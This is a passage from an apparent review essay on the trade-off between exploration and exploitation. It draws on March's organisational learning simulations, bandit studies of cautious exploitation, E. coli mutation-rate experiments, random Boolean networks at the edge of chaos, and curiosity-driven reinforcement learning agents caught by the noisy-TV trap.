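The members of the simulated organisation never act or earn anything, so the model cannot explain why a real organisation would drift towards exploitation. March explained this separately, by the process that he and Levinthal later called the success trap. Suppose an old method earns 10 with perfect skill, and the organisation has 90 per cent of that skill, so it earns 9. A new method could earn 15, but the organisation has only 40 per cent of the skill it needs and would earn 6. It sticks with the old method because that earns more. Practice then raises its skill at the old method to 95 per cent and its earnings to 9.5. To earn as much from the new method, it would now need 63 per cent of the skill, up from 60 per cent, but it still has only 40 per cent because it hasn't practised.

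The effect extends to others who deal with the organisation, such as customers who get used to the old method. Exploitation also brings quicker and surer returns, which adds to the pressure and leads managers, for example, to favour product development over basic research.

March used a second model to show how improvement can hurt an organisation in competition. Each organisation's performance is a random draw from a bell curve, and only the best performer wins. Against a single rival, a higher average always helps and variability makes no difference. As the number of rivals grows, winning depends increasingly on exceptionally good results. Standard procedures often raise the average while making results more uniform, so an organisation can improve yet become less likely to win. When the aim is to avoid coming last, uniform results are an advantage.

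### How far the model supports the general claim

March warned against both extremes, but in his simulation, more exploration gives better results throughout the range when reality is fixed and there is no turnover. Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt the simulation, ran it 10,000 times per setting and found the same pattern. They say some researchers have wrongly cited the model as evidence for an "inverted U", in which a moderate amount of exploration works best.

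One reason for the pattern is that this version of the model measures knowledge only after all learning has stopped, so slow adoption carries almost no penalty. If p1 is 0.01, a member takes 100 periods on average to adopt a correct entry, a delay that would matter to any organisation with a deadline. In Jo's formula, the chance of success approaches 100 per cent as p approaches zero, so settings very close to zero do best. Zero itself fails because members then never learn from the code.

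"Exploration" also has an unusual meaning here. Slow learners take longer to give up their existing beliefs, but they don't try anything new. Rodan added real experiments, in which members replaced their beliefs with random ones. When reality was fixed, this did produce an inverted U, because members who experimented too often threw away accurate beliefs. When reality changed, there were two peaks, which Rodan could not explain and thought might be an artefact of the model. In these simulations, too much exploration therefore does harm mainly when it erases knowledge, as heavy turnover and constant experimentation do.

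The advantage of slow learning also depends on what members believe at the start. Chanda and colleagues replaced 15 per cent of each member's beliefs with false ones. An organisation of mostly slow learners then ended up with correct beliefs about roughly 17 per cent of reality, compared with 35 per cent for one of mostly fast learners. Both had scored over 70 per cent with March's original starting beliefs.

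This reversal comes from majority voting. After the change, a typical member is right about 28 per cent of the facts and wrong about 43 per cent. Because the code starts out blank, almost everyone counts as better informed than the code, and the majority is wrong about most facts. By the end of the second period, the code is wrong about 84 per cent of the facts and right about 7 per cent. Chanda and colleagues explain that slow learning exposes members to this bad code for longer, eroding their remaining accurate beliefs. The disagreement that slow learning preserves is useful only if the organisation can tell which dissenters are right.

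Miller and Martignoni (2016), in *Organizational learning with forgetting*, found that slower learning is not always better when members sometimes forget what they have learned.

March's main findings held when Chanda and colleagues rebuilt his model from the article's text. They then discovered that the original program contained steps the article didn't describe, but omitting these changed the results only slightly. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, argue that publishing a program is not enough, because people find such mismatches between article and program only when they rebuild the model without looking at the original code. Replication shows that the results follow from the model's rules, but not that real organisations behave according to those rules.

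### Partly isolated groups

An organisation can also preserve disagreement by limiting who learns from whom. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) removed the code and let members copy better-performing contacts directly. They linked each member to six others in a small group, then redirected some links to random members outside the group. They also made the problem harder by dividing the 100 facts into sets of five and giving credit for a set only if a member had all five right.

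Organisations did best when about 10 per cent of the links were random. With more, they learned faster at first but lost their variety sooner and ended up knowing less. The average score was about 37 out of 100 when everyone was linked to everyone else, and close to zero when the groups were completely cut off from each other. A member with random beliefs has only a 1 in 243 chance of getting a given set right, so a small group seldom contains anyone worth copying on that set. In this model, unlike March's model with fixed staff, both too little contact and too much lead to lower scores.

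Whole industries can lose variety in a similar way. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) simulated 100 firms, each making 48 yes-or-no decisions whose effects depended on one another. Over the second half of the simulation, an index of the differences between firms fell by 0.140 when they copied the best competitor they could see, but by only 0.060 when they chose from a shared list of successful practices after checking which would suit them. The two arrangements differ both in where ideas come from and in how firms assess them, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more.

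Almirall and Tucci also changed the payoffs halfway through. On average, this shock helped industries whose firms had become alike, because it gave them new improvements to find, and hurt diverse industries, whose shared practices lost value. The diverse industries still finished ahead, and even after a complete change in payoffs they did better than uniform industries that had experienced no shock.

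### Cautious exploitation

In March's model, slow learning preserves differences between people. *Cautious Exploitation*, a paper in *Organization Science*, finds that slow learning has a different advantage for a single organisation that learns from unreliable results. The simulation again uses slot machines, with 100 machines and 100 pulls. The organisation first rates every machine at 0.5. After each pull, it moves its rating of that machine a fraction φ of the way towards 1 if the machine paid, or towards 0 if it didn't. It chooses between machines using the Boltzmann rule, in which a higher temperature means more random exploration.

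The best combination was slow updating (φ = 0.1) with purely greedy choice, which earned about 21 per cent less than always playing the best machine. The worst was slow updating with the highest temperature tested, 0.1, which earned about 44 per cent less than that benchmark. The fastest learners earned around 32 per cent less, whatever the temperature.

The greedy organisation won despite finding worse machines. It typically tried only seven or eight, and the best of these ranked around the 90th percentile. The organisation that explored most tried about 60 and usually found one near the 99th percentile, but could not stick with it. When it played one of the top ten machines in the second-to-last round, it played the same machine in the last round only about 5 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the greedy organisation.

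Suppose one machine has a rating of 0.8 and the other 99 still have 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the organisation chooses the top-rated machine only 17 per cent of the time, because there are so many others. A greedy organisation always chooses it, and with φ = 0.1 it takes five failures in a row to bring the rating below 0.5 and prompt a switch, compared with a single failure if φ were 1.

Unlike this organisation, the greedy gambler could stay on a bad machine for ever, because the gambler used plain averages, which barely move after many pulls. With a constant φ, recent results always matter, so an unlucky run can still make the organisation switch machines after years of success. *Cautious Exploitation* confirms that moderate exploration is best when ratings are plain averages. In a smaller game with ten machines, however, the best version of that approach lost about 12 per cent, slightly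 more than the 11 per cent lost by slow, greedy learning.

Greedy choice also remained best when payout rates changed and in games of up to 10,000 pulls, with φ rising to 0.2 in the longer games. Even with very frequent changes, raising φ from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced the loss only from about 31 to 30 per cent. These comparisons were only with methods that explore at random, so a method that directs its exploration, such as upper confidence bounds, might still do better.

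The advantage disappears when results are reliable. If each machine pays a fixed amount, one pull reveals its value, and a greedy organisation settles for the first machine that pays more than 0.5. Moderate exploration combined with fast updating then works best. *Cautious Exploitation* gives the example of Google's engineers, who can test a change to the search algorithm quickly and clearly, whereas early results from a driverless-car project are a poor guide to its eventual value. March's model is closer to the search example, because the organisation in it identifies better-informed members without error. Its case for exploration is therefore weakest where an organisation cannot easily tell whether a poor result came from a bad idea or bad luck.

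## Bacteria evolving at different mutation rates

Heavy staff turnover harmed March's simulated organisation because every newcomer brought random beliefs. Bacteria face a similar problem with mutations, which are random errors in copying DNA. Natural selection can only favour variants that already exist, so mutation is a population's ultimate source of novelty, while accurate copying protects what already works. Most mutations that affect fitness (success at reproducing) are harmful, so a population that mutates more finds improvements sooner but also suffers more harmful mutations.

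The mutation rate resembles the gambler's ε, the small probability of pulling a machine at random. A gambler who tries a bad machine can leave it on the next pull, but a bacterium passes a harmful mutation on to its descendants. The bacteria in the experiments below also reproduce asexually, so a good mutation and a bad one in the same cell are normally inherited together.

### Eigen's error threshold

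The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much error a population can tolerate. Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, considered molecules that copy themselves, as the earliest forms of life may have done. Suppose one sequence, L sites long, reproduces σ times as fast as all others, and each site has a probability u of a copying error. A copy is then free of errors with probability (1 − u)ᴸ. Errors in the other sequences almost never recreate the best one, so it persists only if its advantage outweighs its copying errors:

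σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1.

When u is small, this is approximately u < ln σ / L. For a sequence of 1,000 sites with a tenfold advantage, the limit is about 0.0023 errors per site, or 2.3 errors per copy. At that rate, only one copy in ten has no errors, which cancels the tenfold advantage.

A hundredfold advantage only doubles the tolerable error rate, while doubling the length of the sequence halves it. Eigen concluded that copying has to become more accurate as evolution produces longer sequences. He also noted that a population with perfect copying (u = 0) could not evolve further. The best sequence already present takes over permanently, which is ideal only if no better one exists and conditions never change.

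The best sequence becomes rare well before the threshold. In the example, it makes up 89 per cent of the population when u is 0.0001, 30 per cent when u is 0.001 and 4 per cent when u is 0.002. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) compare this decline to mountains that slope down gradually to a plain.

Crossing the error threshold doesn't necessarily kill the population, because the type that displaces the fittest one may still be able to replace itself. In an example from Bull and colleagues, the fitter of two types leaves three offspring and the other leaves two, but mutations spoil the fitter type's offspring twice as often. When mutations spoil half of the fitter type's offspring and a quarter of the other's, each type leaves 1.5 intact offspring. At higher mutation rates the fitter type disappears, but the other survives until mutations spoil more than half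 of its offspring and it can no longer replace itself.

Eigen's formula also makes the simplifying assumption that one sequence is best and all others are equally inferior. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, argues that no such threshold exists if some mutations are lethal, because dead mutants cannot crowd out the best sequence. That seems too sweeping, since Bull and colleagues' example has a threshold even though all mutations in the hardier type are lethal. But real organisms have no single threshold calculable from genome length alone, so we need experiments to find out how much mutation they can tolerate.

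### Four strains over 3,000 generations

In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) compared four strains of *E. coli*, one with the normal mutation rate and three with rates 16, 22 and 139 times higher. They kept eight populations of each strain in constant conditions for about 3,000 generations. They measured fitness as maximum growth rate and compared each population with its own ancestor.

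| Mutation rate, relative to the lowest | Fitness gain by generation 1,000 | Fitness gain by generation 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| 22 | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| 139 | 0.57 | 0.6 |

At generation 1,000, the highest-rate strain was ahead in fitness and the lowest-rate strain had gained none. Over the next 2,000 generations, the highest-rate strain gained almost nothing more on average, while the others gained between 0.7 and 0.9. The highest-rate strain's average combines populations that ended with high fitness and populations that ended close to where they started. Most of the low-fitness populations had gained fitness and then lost it.

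The best mutation rate therefore depended on when the researchers measured the result. A high mutation rate did best early on because the improvements came first and the harm took longer to build up. By contrast, a short game with slot machines favours exploitation.

The final averages are weaker evidence than the changes over time. Each has a standard error of 0.2, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 could easily be chance, and the difference between 1.1 and 0.6 is slightly less than two standard errors of the difference. The third strain also started with much lower fitness than the others, which may have left it more room to improve. The eight populations with the highest mutation rate were not fully independent, because their shared ancestor had already accumulated mutations at 64 sites before the researchers divided it.

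Every strain mutated, so the experiment cannot show what happens to a population that never changes. It also did not test rates near completely random DNA. The highest-rate strain had about 0.036 new point mutations (changes to a single letter of DNA) per genome per generation, so around 96 per cent of its copies had none. In the strain that gained the most, more than 99 per cent had none. The best rate tested was therefore very close to perfect copying, and the harmful one was not much further away.

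Eigen's formula doesn't explain why the highest-rate strain did badly. With 96 per cent of copies intact, a variant should persist if its advantage is more than about 4 per cent, yet several populations lost nearly everything they had gained. Sprouffske and colleagues compared their results with several models of decline at high mutation rates, some of which predicted a small loss of fitness, but none predicted a loss as large as the one they observed.

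The researchers also tested whether a more varied population copes better with unfamiliar conditions by exposing two evolved populations of each strain to 96 stressful chemicals. The highest-rate populations grew in none of them, while the others grew in 42 to 60. But the highest-rate ancestor had also failed to grow in any of them, so the strain may have been unusually sensitive from the start. Among the other three strains, mutation rate and tolerance had no simple relationship.

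### Twelve faster-mutating strains

Shibai, Izutsu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation*, tested more mutation rates over a much shorter time. They compared normal *E. coli* with 12 strains that mutated roughly 6 to 400 times as fast, under five stressful conditions. Adaptation generally sped up with the mutation rate, except in the strain with the highest rate, whose slowdown was statistically significant under only two of the five conditions.

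This experiment lasted about 70 generations, far too short for the slow decline that Sprouffske and colleagues observed. But the strain with the highest mutation rate acquired about one new mutation per generation, nearly 30 times as many as the fastest-mutating strain in the 2018 experiment, so harmful mutations could have accumulated quickly. The strain also grew unusually slowly at the start. Shibai and colleagues say that harmful mutations could have caused this, or that it could be a direct side effect of the genetic changes that raised the strain's mutation rate, and that they have no data to decide between the two.

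Both experiments found that raising the mutation rate was beneficial over a wide range, with signs of harm at the highest rates. The evidence for the benefits is stronger because it comes from many strains, while the evidence for harm comes from one strain in each experiment.

### How mutation rates rise and fall

Mutation rates can evolve because genes control how accurately a cell copies and repairs its DNA. A variant that makes copying less accurate, called a mutator, usually has no direct benefit. But if it causes a helpful mutation in a population that reproduces asexually, the two are inherited together, and the mutator spreads along with the helpful mutation, a process called hitchhiking. This requires no foresight, since selection acts on mutations that have already happened.

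Severe stress gives mutations that raise the mutation rate more opportunities to spread alongside the beneficial mutations they help produce. Swings, Van den Bergh and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress*, exposed 20 populations of *E. coli* to gradually increasing concentrations of alcohol for about two years. The eight that became highly tolerant all had mutation rates above the original level. The other 12 had rates below the original level and repeatedly died out, so the researchers had to restart them from stored samples. However, the two populations with the highest mutation rates became less tolerant than some with more modest increases.

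When the alcohol concentration stayed constant, mutation rates fell again. Swings and colleagues kept one fast-mutating population at the same concentration for about 150 generations, and its rate returned almost to the original level. When they raised the rate again by disabling a DNA repair gene, more cells died, and the altered strain quickly lost out in competition with the unaltered one. Once a population has adapted, fewer mutations are beneficial, but harmful ones still kill cells.

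High mutation rates can also spread when conditions are constant, as long as the bacteria can still become better adapted. Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single strain in 1988, and they have since evolved for more than 73,000 generations. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) reports that six populations evolved high mutation rates, which later fell in three of them. In one of the three, a second mutation reversed the change that had damaged DNA repair, and the rate returned to about its original level.

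How often the environment changes also affects how mutation rates evolve. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, Wei, Ho and colleagues (2022) gave different *E. coli* populations fresh food every 1, 10 or 100 days. After 1,000 days, single-letter mutation rates in normal strains on the 10-day cycle averaged 121 times the original, while rates on the 1-day and 100-day cycles had changed little. Mutators were detectable in one population after only 59 generations. Wei and colleagues suggest that hitchhiking is strongest when conditions change at an intermediate pace.

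*Evolutionary Advantage of Diversity-Generating Retroelements in Switching Environments* (2026) models a site whose best state keeps switching and finds that the best mutation rate is roughly one divided by the time between switches. If conditions switch every 100 generations, the site should mutate about once per 100 generations. As with staff turnover in March's organisation, more novelty is needed when the environment changes faster. If the environment changes slowly, a rate somewhat below the best one does little harm, because the population still has time to adapt.

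The same model describes how bacteria can vary some sites rapidly while protecting others. Some carry diversity-generating retroelements, genetic elements that copy a template into a particular stretch of DNA and make frequent errors wherever the template has the letter A. Sites copied from other letters mutate much less.

Cells can also change their mutation rate without waiting for mutators to spread. *E. coli*, for example, often mutates more when it grows slowly. *Growth rate-dependent mutations and phenotypic switching facilitate rapid adaptation* (Grishechkin and Karin, 2026) models why this might help. In this model, a fixed high rate moves a badly adapted population quickly towards the best form but then keeps scattering it around that form, while a fixed low rate keeps the population closer to the best form but takes longer to get there. The best rate is high when growth is poor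 and low once the population has adapted. This resembles how the gambler reduces ε over time, except that the mutation rate depends on current performance, so it can rise again after conditions change.

The advantage depends on the size of the response. In Grishechkin and Karin's simulations, a response that suited one environment led to slow adaptation and many harmful mutations in another. Biologists still debate whether the link between slow growth and mutation is an adaptation or a by-product of how cells cope with stress.

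Mutators do not always give a population its best chance of surviving a crisis. Tuffaha and Wahl (2025), in *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue*, modelled populations that would die out unless a particular mutation saved them. Mutators improved the odds of survival most when the normal mutation rate was low. If it was already high, multiplying it brought the cells closer to the point at which mutations stopped them reproducing.

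### Why the mutation rate is not zero

In 1937, the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection doesn't drive the mutation rate to zero if most mutations with any effect are harmful. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (Liu and Zhang, 2021) describes two forces that oppose such a reduction. Selection for helpful mutations also favours the mutators that produced them, and copying and repairing DNA accurately takes a cell time and energy.

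A rival explanation, the drift-barrier hypothesis, relies on neither force. As the mutation rate falls, each further reduction prevents fewer harmful mutations and so brings a smaller benefit. Eventually the benefit is too small for selection to overcome chance differences in which individuals reproduce. Chance matters less in large populations, so they should evolve lower mutation rates. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* notes that this fits the broad pattern across species. Single-celled organisms with enormous populations have mutation rates per generation 100 to 1,000 times lower than those of vertebrates, although it is less clear that population size explains the differences among vertebrates.

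Liu and Zhang tested the hypothesis in yeast by letting mutations accumulate with very little selection. If selection had already pushed the mutation rate as low as it could, random changes should nearly always have raised it. Among 44 lines, the rate rose significantly in 19 but fell significantly in 13, and by at least half in ten of those 13. They also estimated that the normal rate is more than 3,000 times the drift barrier in yeast and about 2,000 times in *E. coli*.

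Wei and colleagues viewed the hypothesis more favourably because, in their own experiment, normal strains that went through severe reductions in population size evolved somewhat higher mutation rates, as the drift barrier predicts. They accept that the hypothesis cannot explain the very high rates on the 10-day food cycle. Population size is clearly not the only influence on mutation rates. Humans have far smaller populations than bacteria, yet *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* reports that they have one of the lowest known mutation rates per division of the cells that lead to eggs and sperm.

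If helpful mutations keep the mutation rate above zero, populations that copied their DNA too accurately must have lost out through a lack of novelty, which would support the claim that pure protection is harmful. But mutation may persist because removing it would take too much time and energy, or because the benefit would be too small for selection to favor it (the drift barrier). In either case, it would persist whether or not the population needs anything new. Liu and Zhang's results suggest that selection opposes lower mutation rates in yeast, but the reason could be the time and energy needed for accurate copying, the value of new mutations, or both.

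## Networks between frozen order and chaos

Genes switch each other on and off, so a change to one can affect many others. In 1969 the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced a simple model of such interactions, the random Boolean network. Depending on its wiring and rules, such a network either damps small disturbances or amplifies them. Many researchers have argued that networks compute best at the boundary between these two behaviors, known as the edge of chaos.

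### How a disturbance spreads

Each node in a random Boolean network is either on (1) or off (0). It takes inputs from K randomly chosen nodes and has a rule that gives its next state for every combination of inputs. With two inputs, the rule has four entries, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each entry is 1 with probability p. All the nodes update at once, and the wiring and rules never change.

Suppose we copy a network, flip one node in the copy and run both versions for one step. The flipped node feeds K other nodes on average. Each of those now looks up a different entry in its rule, and two entries differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The average number of nodes that differ after one step, known as the sensitivity, is therefore

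2p(1 − p)K.

With p = 0.5, this is simply K/2. The table shows what happens in a very large network.

| K | Nodes that differ after 1 step | After 10 steps | Type of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | Ordered |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Critical |
| 3 | 1.5 | 58 | Chaotic |

When K = 2, the effects of single flips vary a lot around the average. About 37 per cent of flips leave no difference after one step, while a few spread widely. The boundary also depends on p. If p is 0.9, most entries are the same and the sensitivity is only 0.18K, so a network stays ordered with as many as five inputs per node.

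In a finite network, the difference at K = 3 cannot keep growing. It levels off when about 38 per cent of the nodes differ, because each step then removes as many differences as it creates.

These calculations use an approximation by the physicists Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau, which treats the network as if its wiring and rules were redrawn at every step. *Damage Spreading and Criticality in Finite Random Dynamical Networks* reports that for small disturbances, the true boundary between order and chaos differs systematically from the predicted one, even in large networks.

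Order and chaos are only analogues of pure protection and pure novelty-seeking, because these networks have no goals and make no choices. An ordered network returns to its previous course because its wiring and rules cancel disturbances, and a chaotic one produces new states without seeking them. The comparison is still useful because the two types of network fail at computation in different ways.

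### Training only a readout

In reservoir computing, an engineer feeds a signal into a fixed network, the reservoir, and trains only a readout, which turns a weighted sum of the nodes' states into an answer. Training takes little computation, and the reservoir can be a physical device that nobody knows how to adjust. But the readout can use only the information that remains in the reservoir.

A good reservoir must respond differently to different recent inputs and eventually lose the effects of old ones. In an ordered network, these effects fade too soon. If an input changes 100 nodes in a network with K = 1, then seven steps later, on average, fewer than one node still differs from what it would have been without the change, so the readout has almost no information about the input. In a chaotic network, the effects can persist so long that two signals differing only in their first bit leave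 it in very different states. This makes it hard for the readout to detect what the two signals have in common.

Snyder, Goudarzi and Teuscher (2013), in *Computational Capabilities of Random Automata Networks for Reservoir Computing*, compared 500-node networks with an average of one, two or three inputs per node. The readout had to compute either the majority value of several recent bits or their parity (whether the number of 1s was odd). Parity is harder because losing a single bit reduces the answer to a guess.

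Networks with K = 1 could solve both tasks perfectly for three bits, but did no better than chance on the parity of seven bits. Networks with K = 3 performed well on longer windows when the whole signal was only 10 bits long, but much worse when it was 100 bits long. Networks with K = 2 avoided both sharp declines.

The approximation above suggests why the length of the signal mattered. In a 500-node network with K = 3, one changed node leads to about 47 differences after 10 steps and eventually about 190, so a short signal ends before its first bits have had their full effect.

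The best connectivity isn't always 2, however. Earlier studies had put it anywhere from 1 to 8. Vibe, Hubin and Nichele offered a partial explanation in *Optimal Connectivity of Random Boolean Networks for Reservoir Computing* (October 2026). They tested 7,560 designs, with 20 random networks of 512 nodes for each. When only four nodes received the input, the best connectivity for the majority task was 2.5, on the chaotic side of the boundary. When all 512 received it, the best value was 1.75 or 2, depending on whether the readout used all the network's recent states or only the last one. This may be because an input that reaches more nodes causes more disturbance, so the network itself has to be less chaotic, but they did not test this.

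Always choosing K = 2 lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points with four input nodes, but by at most 0.2 points with 64 or more. The tasks were hard even for good designs. Using only the network's last state, the best design identified the majority of five bits 80 per cent of the time when the bits were five steps old, and 67 per cent of the time when they were ten steps old. For parity, the best score at five steps was 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

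Vibe and colleagues also repeated an earlier test of how well networks tell signals apart. They fed 25 different signals into networks of 25 nodes and counted the independent patterns among the final states. The average was 1.5 at K = 1 and 24.9 at K = 8. The low average at K = 1 exaggerates the weakness of ordered networks, because in more than a third of them the random wiring never connected the input to anything. When the researchers connected the input directly to five nodes, the average rose only to 4.2. The score at K = 8 also overstates how well those networks tell signals apart, since they produce different states even for signals whose recent values were the same.

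Chance differences in wiring also mattered. With the best design for each version of the task, the top network of 20 beat the typical one by 6 to 28 percentage points. Some networks scored 100 per cent even though the typical network of the same design was barely better than guessing. Connectivity therefore indicates how well a network is likely to perform, but an engineer who can test many networks may gain more by picking the best one than by adjusting connectivity.

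### The edge-of-chaos claim and its critics

The claim that computation works best near this boundary is older than reservoir computing. It began with cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all follow the same rule for responding to their neighbours. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) recounts how Christopher Langton described each rule by a number, λ. If cells are either 0 or 1, λ is the fraction of the rule's outputs that are 1. When λ is near zero, typical automata settle into a fixed pattern. At higher values they repeat a cycle, then produce long-lived complex patterns, and finally behave almost randomly. Langton reasoned that computation requires storing information and sending it over long distances, and that automata near the transition to chaos are the most likely to do both.

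Norman Packard tested this idea in 1988 by evolving rules on a computer. The rules had to determine whether more than half the cells in a row started as 1, although each cell updated using only its own state and those of three neighbours on either side. Packard concluded that evolution favoured rules near the transitions to chaos, which he located at λ values of roughly 0.25 and 0.80.

Mitchell and colleagues ran a similar experiment and got very different results. They concluded that Packard had misinterpreted his results and that his conclusion conflicted with the mathematics of the task. Swapping all the 0s and 1s at the start should reverse the answer. A rule that treats 0s and 1s alike in this way has equal numbers of 0 and 1 entries, so its λ is 0.5, far from both transitions. They also pointed out that λ predicts only average behaviour, and that two rules with the same λ can behave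 very differently.

This removed an influential piece of evidence that evolution leads to the edge of chaos, but it concerned only one task and one kind of automaton. Snyder and colleagues later showed that the boundary between order and chaos can matter in Boolean networks. Results from other reservoirs are more mixed.

*Excitatory/Inhibitory Balance Emerges as a Key Factor for RBN Performance* (Calvet, Rouat and Reulet, 2023) studies networks of 10,000 nodes. Each node adds up 16 weighted inputs and switches on if the total is positive. The formula 2p(1 − p)K doesn't apply directly to these networks. They have two transitions to chaos, one when about 94 per cent of the connections are inhibitory (they push nodes towards off) and another when about 60 per cent are excitatory (they push nodes towards on).

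The researchers tested how well the networks could recall random noise and predict a standard irregular signal ten steps ahead. Mostly excitatory networks did well only around their transition, which fits the edge-of-chaos claim, though some did much better than others. Mostly inhibitory networks did well over a far wider range. They predicted best roughly at the transition, but their memory was slightly worse there than on either side.

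Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, found two reservoirs that perform best away from the edge. In one, the reservoir's own activity became so complex near the edge that its state no longer reliably tracked the input. The other responded more slowly as it approached the edge and could not keep up with a fast-changing signal. A longer memory made it worse at this task. When Carroll gave it a different signal, it performed best at the edge.

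Carroll's two examples disprove a universal rule, but they don't show how common exceptions are, because Carroll found them by searching through random settings for reservoirs of both kinds. In the tutorial review *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the rule is "not universally valid", but they rely on Carroll's paper for this and add no new test.

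The same review describes evidence favouring the edge between order and chaos in LSTMs, a type of neural network whose internal connections change during training. To test whether a trained LSTM is ordered or chaotic, researchers cut off its input, nudge its internal state and check whether it drifts away from the un-nudged version. Training gradually moved the networks from order into chaos, and they did best on unseen data when they first crossed over. Training changes much else at the same time, so the crossing may not be why they performed well.

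### Gene networks close to the boundary

If the boundary helps living things to adapt, evolution might have brought their gene networks close to it. Daniels, Kim and colleagues calculated the sensitivity of 66 published models of gene networks from animals, plants, bacteria and viruses (*Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks*, 2018). The values clustered around 1. Random networks with the same average number of inputs and average p were much more chaotic.

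The real networks were less sensitive for two main reasons. Genes with many inputs tended to have rules that gave the same output for most input combinations, and most rules allowed a single input to determine the output. For example, a gene that turns on only when all three of its inputs are on will stay off if any one of them is off. This rule's sensitivity is 0.75, half the average for a random three-input rule with p = 0.5.

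Daniels and colleagues suggest that evolution has tuned the interactions between genes to keep the whole network near the boundary. Their results are consistent with this, but the researchers did not test whether organisms with networks nearer the boundary survive better. The networks are also models that biologists built to reproduce particular processes, and they may leave out interactions that would change the sensitivity.

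### Alternating between flexible and rigid phases

A system could also balance the extremes by switching between them. In *Plasticity-rigidity cycles*, Csermely (2015) proposes that this is a general way for complex systems to adapt. Csermely calls a system plastic if it has many possible responses to a change and rigid if it has few, so "plasticity" here is broader than the ability to keep learning. The system finds new responses in a plastic phase, then selects and refines the best of them in a rigid phase. Some bacterial populations follow a similar pattern, evolving higher mutation rates under stress and lower ones afterwards.

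The idea draws on simulated annealing, a search method named after the heating and slow cooling of metal. While the search is "hot", the program accepts many changes that make its solution worse, so it can escape mediocre ones. As the search "cools", it accepts fewer of these changes. Csermely cites work in which repeated heating and cooling found better solutions than a single round, which is the equivalent of a gambler steadily reducing ε.

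The other evidence consists of examples from many fields. Glass spheres in a cylinder pack more tightly after repeated heating and cooling. Molecules called chaperones help proteins fold by repeatedly stretching and releasing them. Young zebra finches learned better if their songs varied more in complexity from one phase to the next during 45 days of training. In people learning a motor skill, early changes in the flexibility of brain networks predicted how well they learned in later sessions. Csermely even includes business cycles, in which periods of innovation alternate with periods of stagnation.

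The evidence from these examples differs greatly in strength. With the spheres, experimenters imposed the cycles and observed the result. The finch and brain studies found correlations, so the finches or people who learned well may have differed in other ways. The business cycles show that economies alternate between phases, but not that they would adapt less well if they didn't. To show that alternation itself helps, an experiment would have to compare it with a constant, intermediate level of flexibility.

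Csermely acknowledges that no general mathematical framework yet connects the different kinds of plasticity and rigidity, that some of the proposed molecular cycles lack experimental proof, and that nobody has explained how systems avoid becoming too plastic or too rigid. Without a common measure, one can easily find flexible and rigid phases in almost any process of change, which makes the general proposal hard to disprove.

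## Agents rewarded for surprise and agents rewarded for its absence

Random Boolean networks have no goals, so order in them only resembles protecting what one has, and chaos only resembles seeking novelty. Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test, because an engineer can reward an agent only for novelty or only for its absence. Researchers have built both kinds of agent. Some do nothing useful, while others learn to play video games without being rewarded for the score.

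### Curiosity and the noisy TV

In many tasks the reward comes only at the end, so an agent that starts out acting at random may never receive any. One remedy is a curiosity reward, which the agent's own program generates. A model predicts what the agent will observe next, and the agent's reward is the size of the prediction error. Familiar places become predictable and stop producing reward, which pushes the agent towards places it doesn't know.

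In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. The curious agents outscored random ones in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how the model represented the screen. One reason is that an agent that loses all its lives returns to the start of the game, which it can already predict, so a curious agent learns to stay alive. This incentive depends on the game restarting, which does not happen when a robot wrecks itself. Another reason, Burda and colleagues suggest, is that designers arrange their games so that seeking novelty leads players towards progress.

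A prediction can fail because the model hasn't learned enough or because the outcome is random. Suppose an agent's reward is its prediction error, which starts at 1 in a new room and halves with each visit. The total reward from the room can never exceed 2. Now suppose a television shows 0 or 1 at random. The best guess is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time. From the fourth visit onwards, the room gives less reward than the television. An agent that maximises this reward will eventually stay in front of the television, which is why researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

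Burda and colleagues did not see this happen in their games, so they built a nine-room maze to produce it. The agent started as far as possible from the goal. It never found the goal when reaching it was the only reward, but typically learned to get there every time once a curiosity reward was added. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. These agents had a goal reward to draw them away from the screen, which a purely curious agent would lack.

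The trap can also arise by accident. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes one in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives through mazes robbing banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. A curious agent learned to drive in and out repeatedly, dropping dynamite that exploded at unpredictable moments. It covered much less of the maze than before, yet its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared underneath the car. A trapped agent can therefore look like a good explorer when judged by game score, the measure Burda and colleagues mainly relied on.

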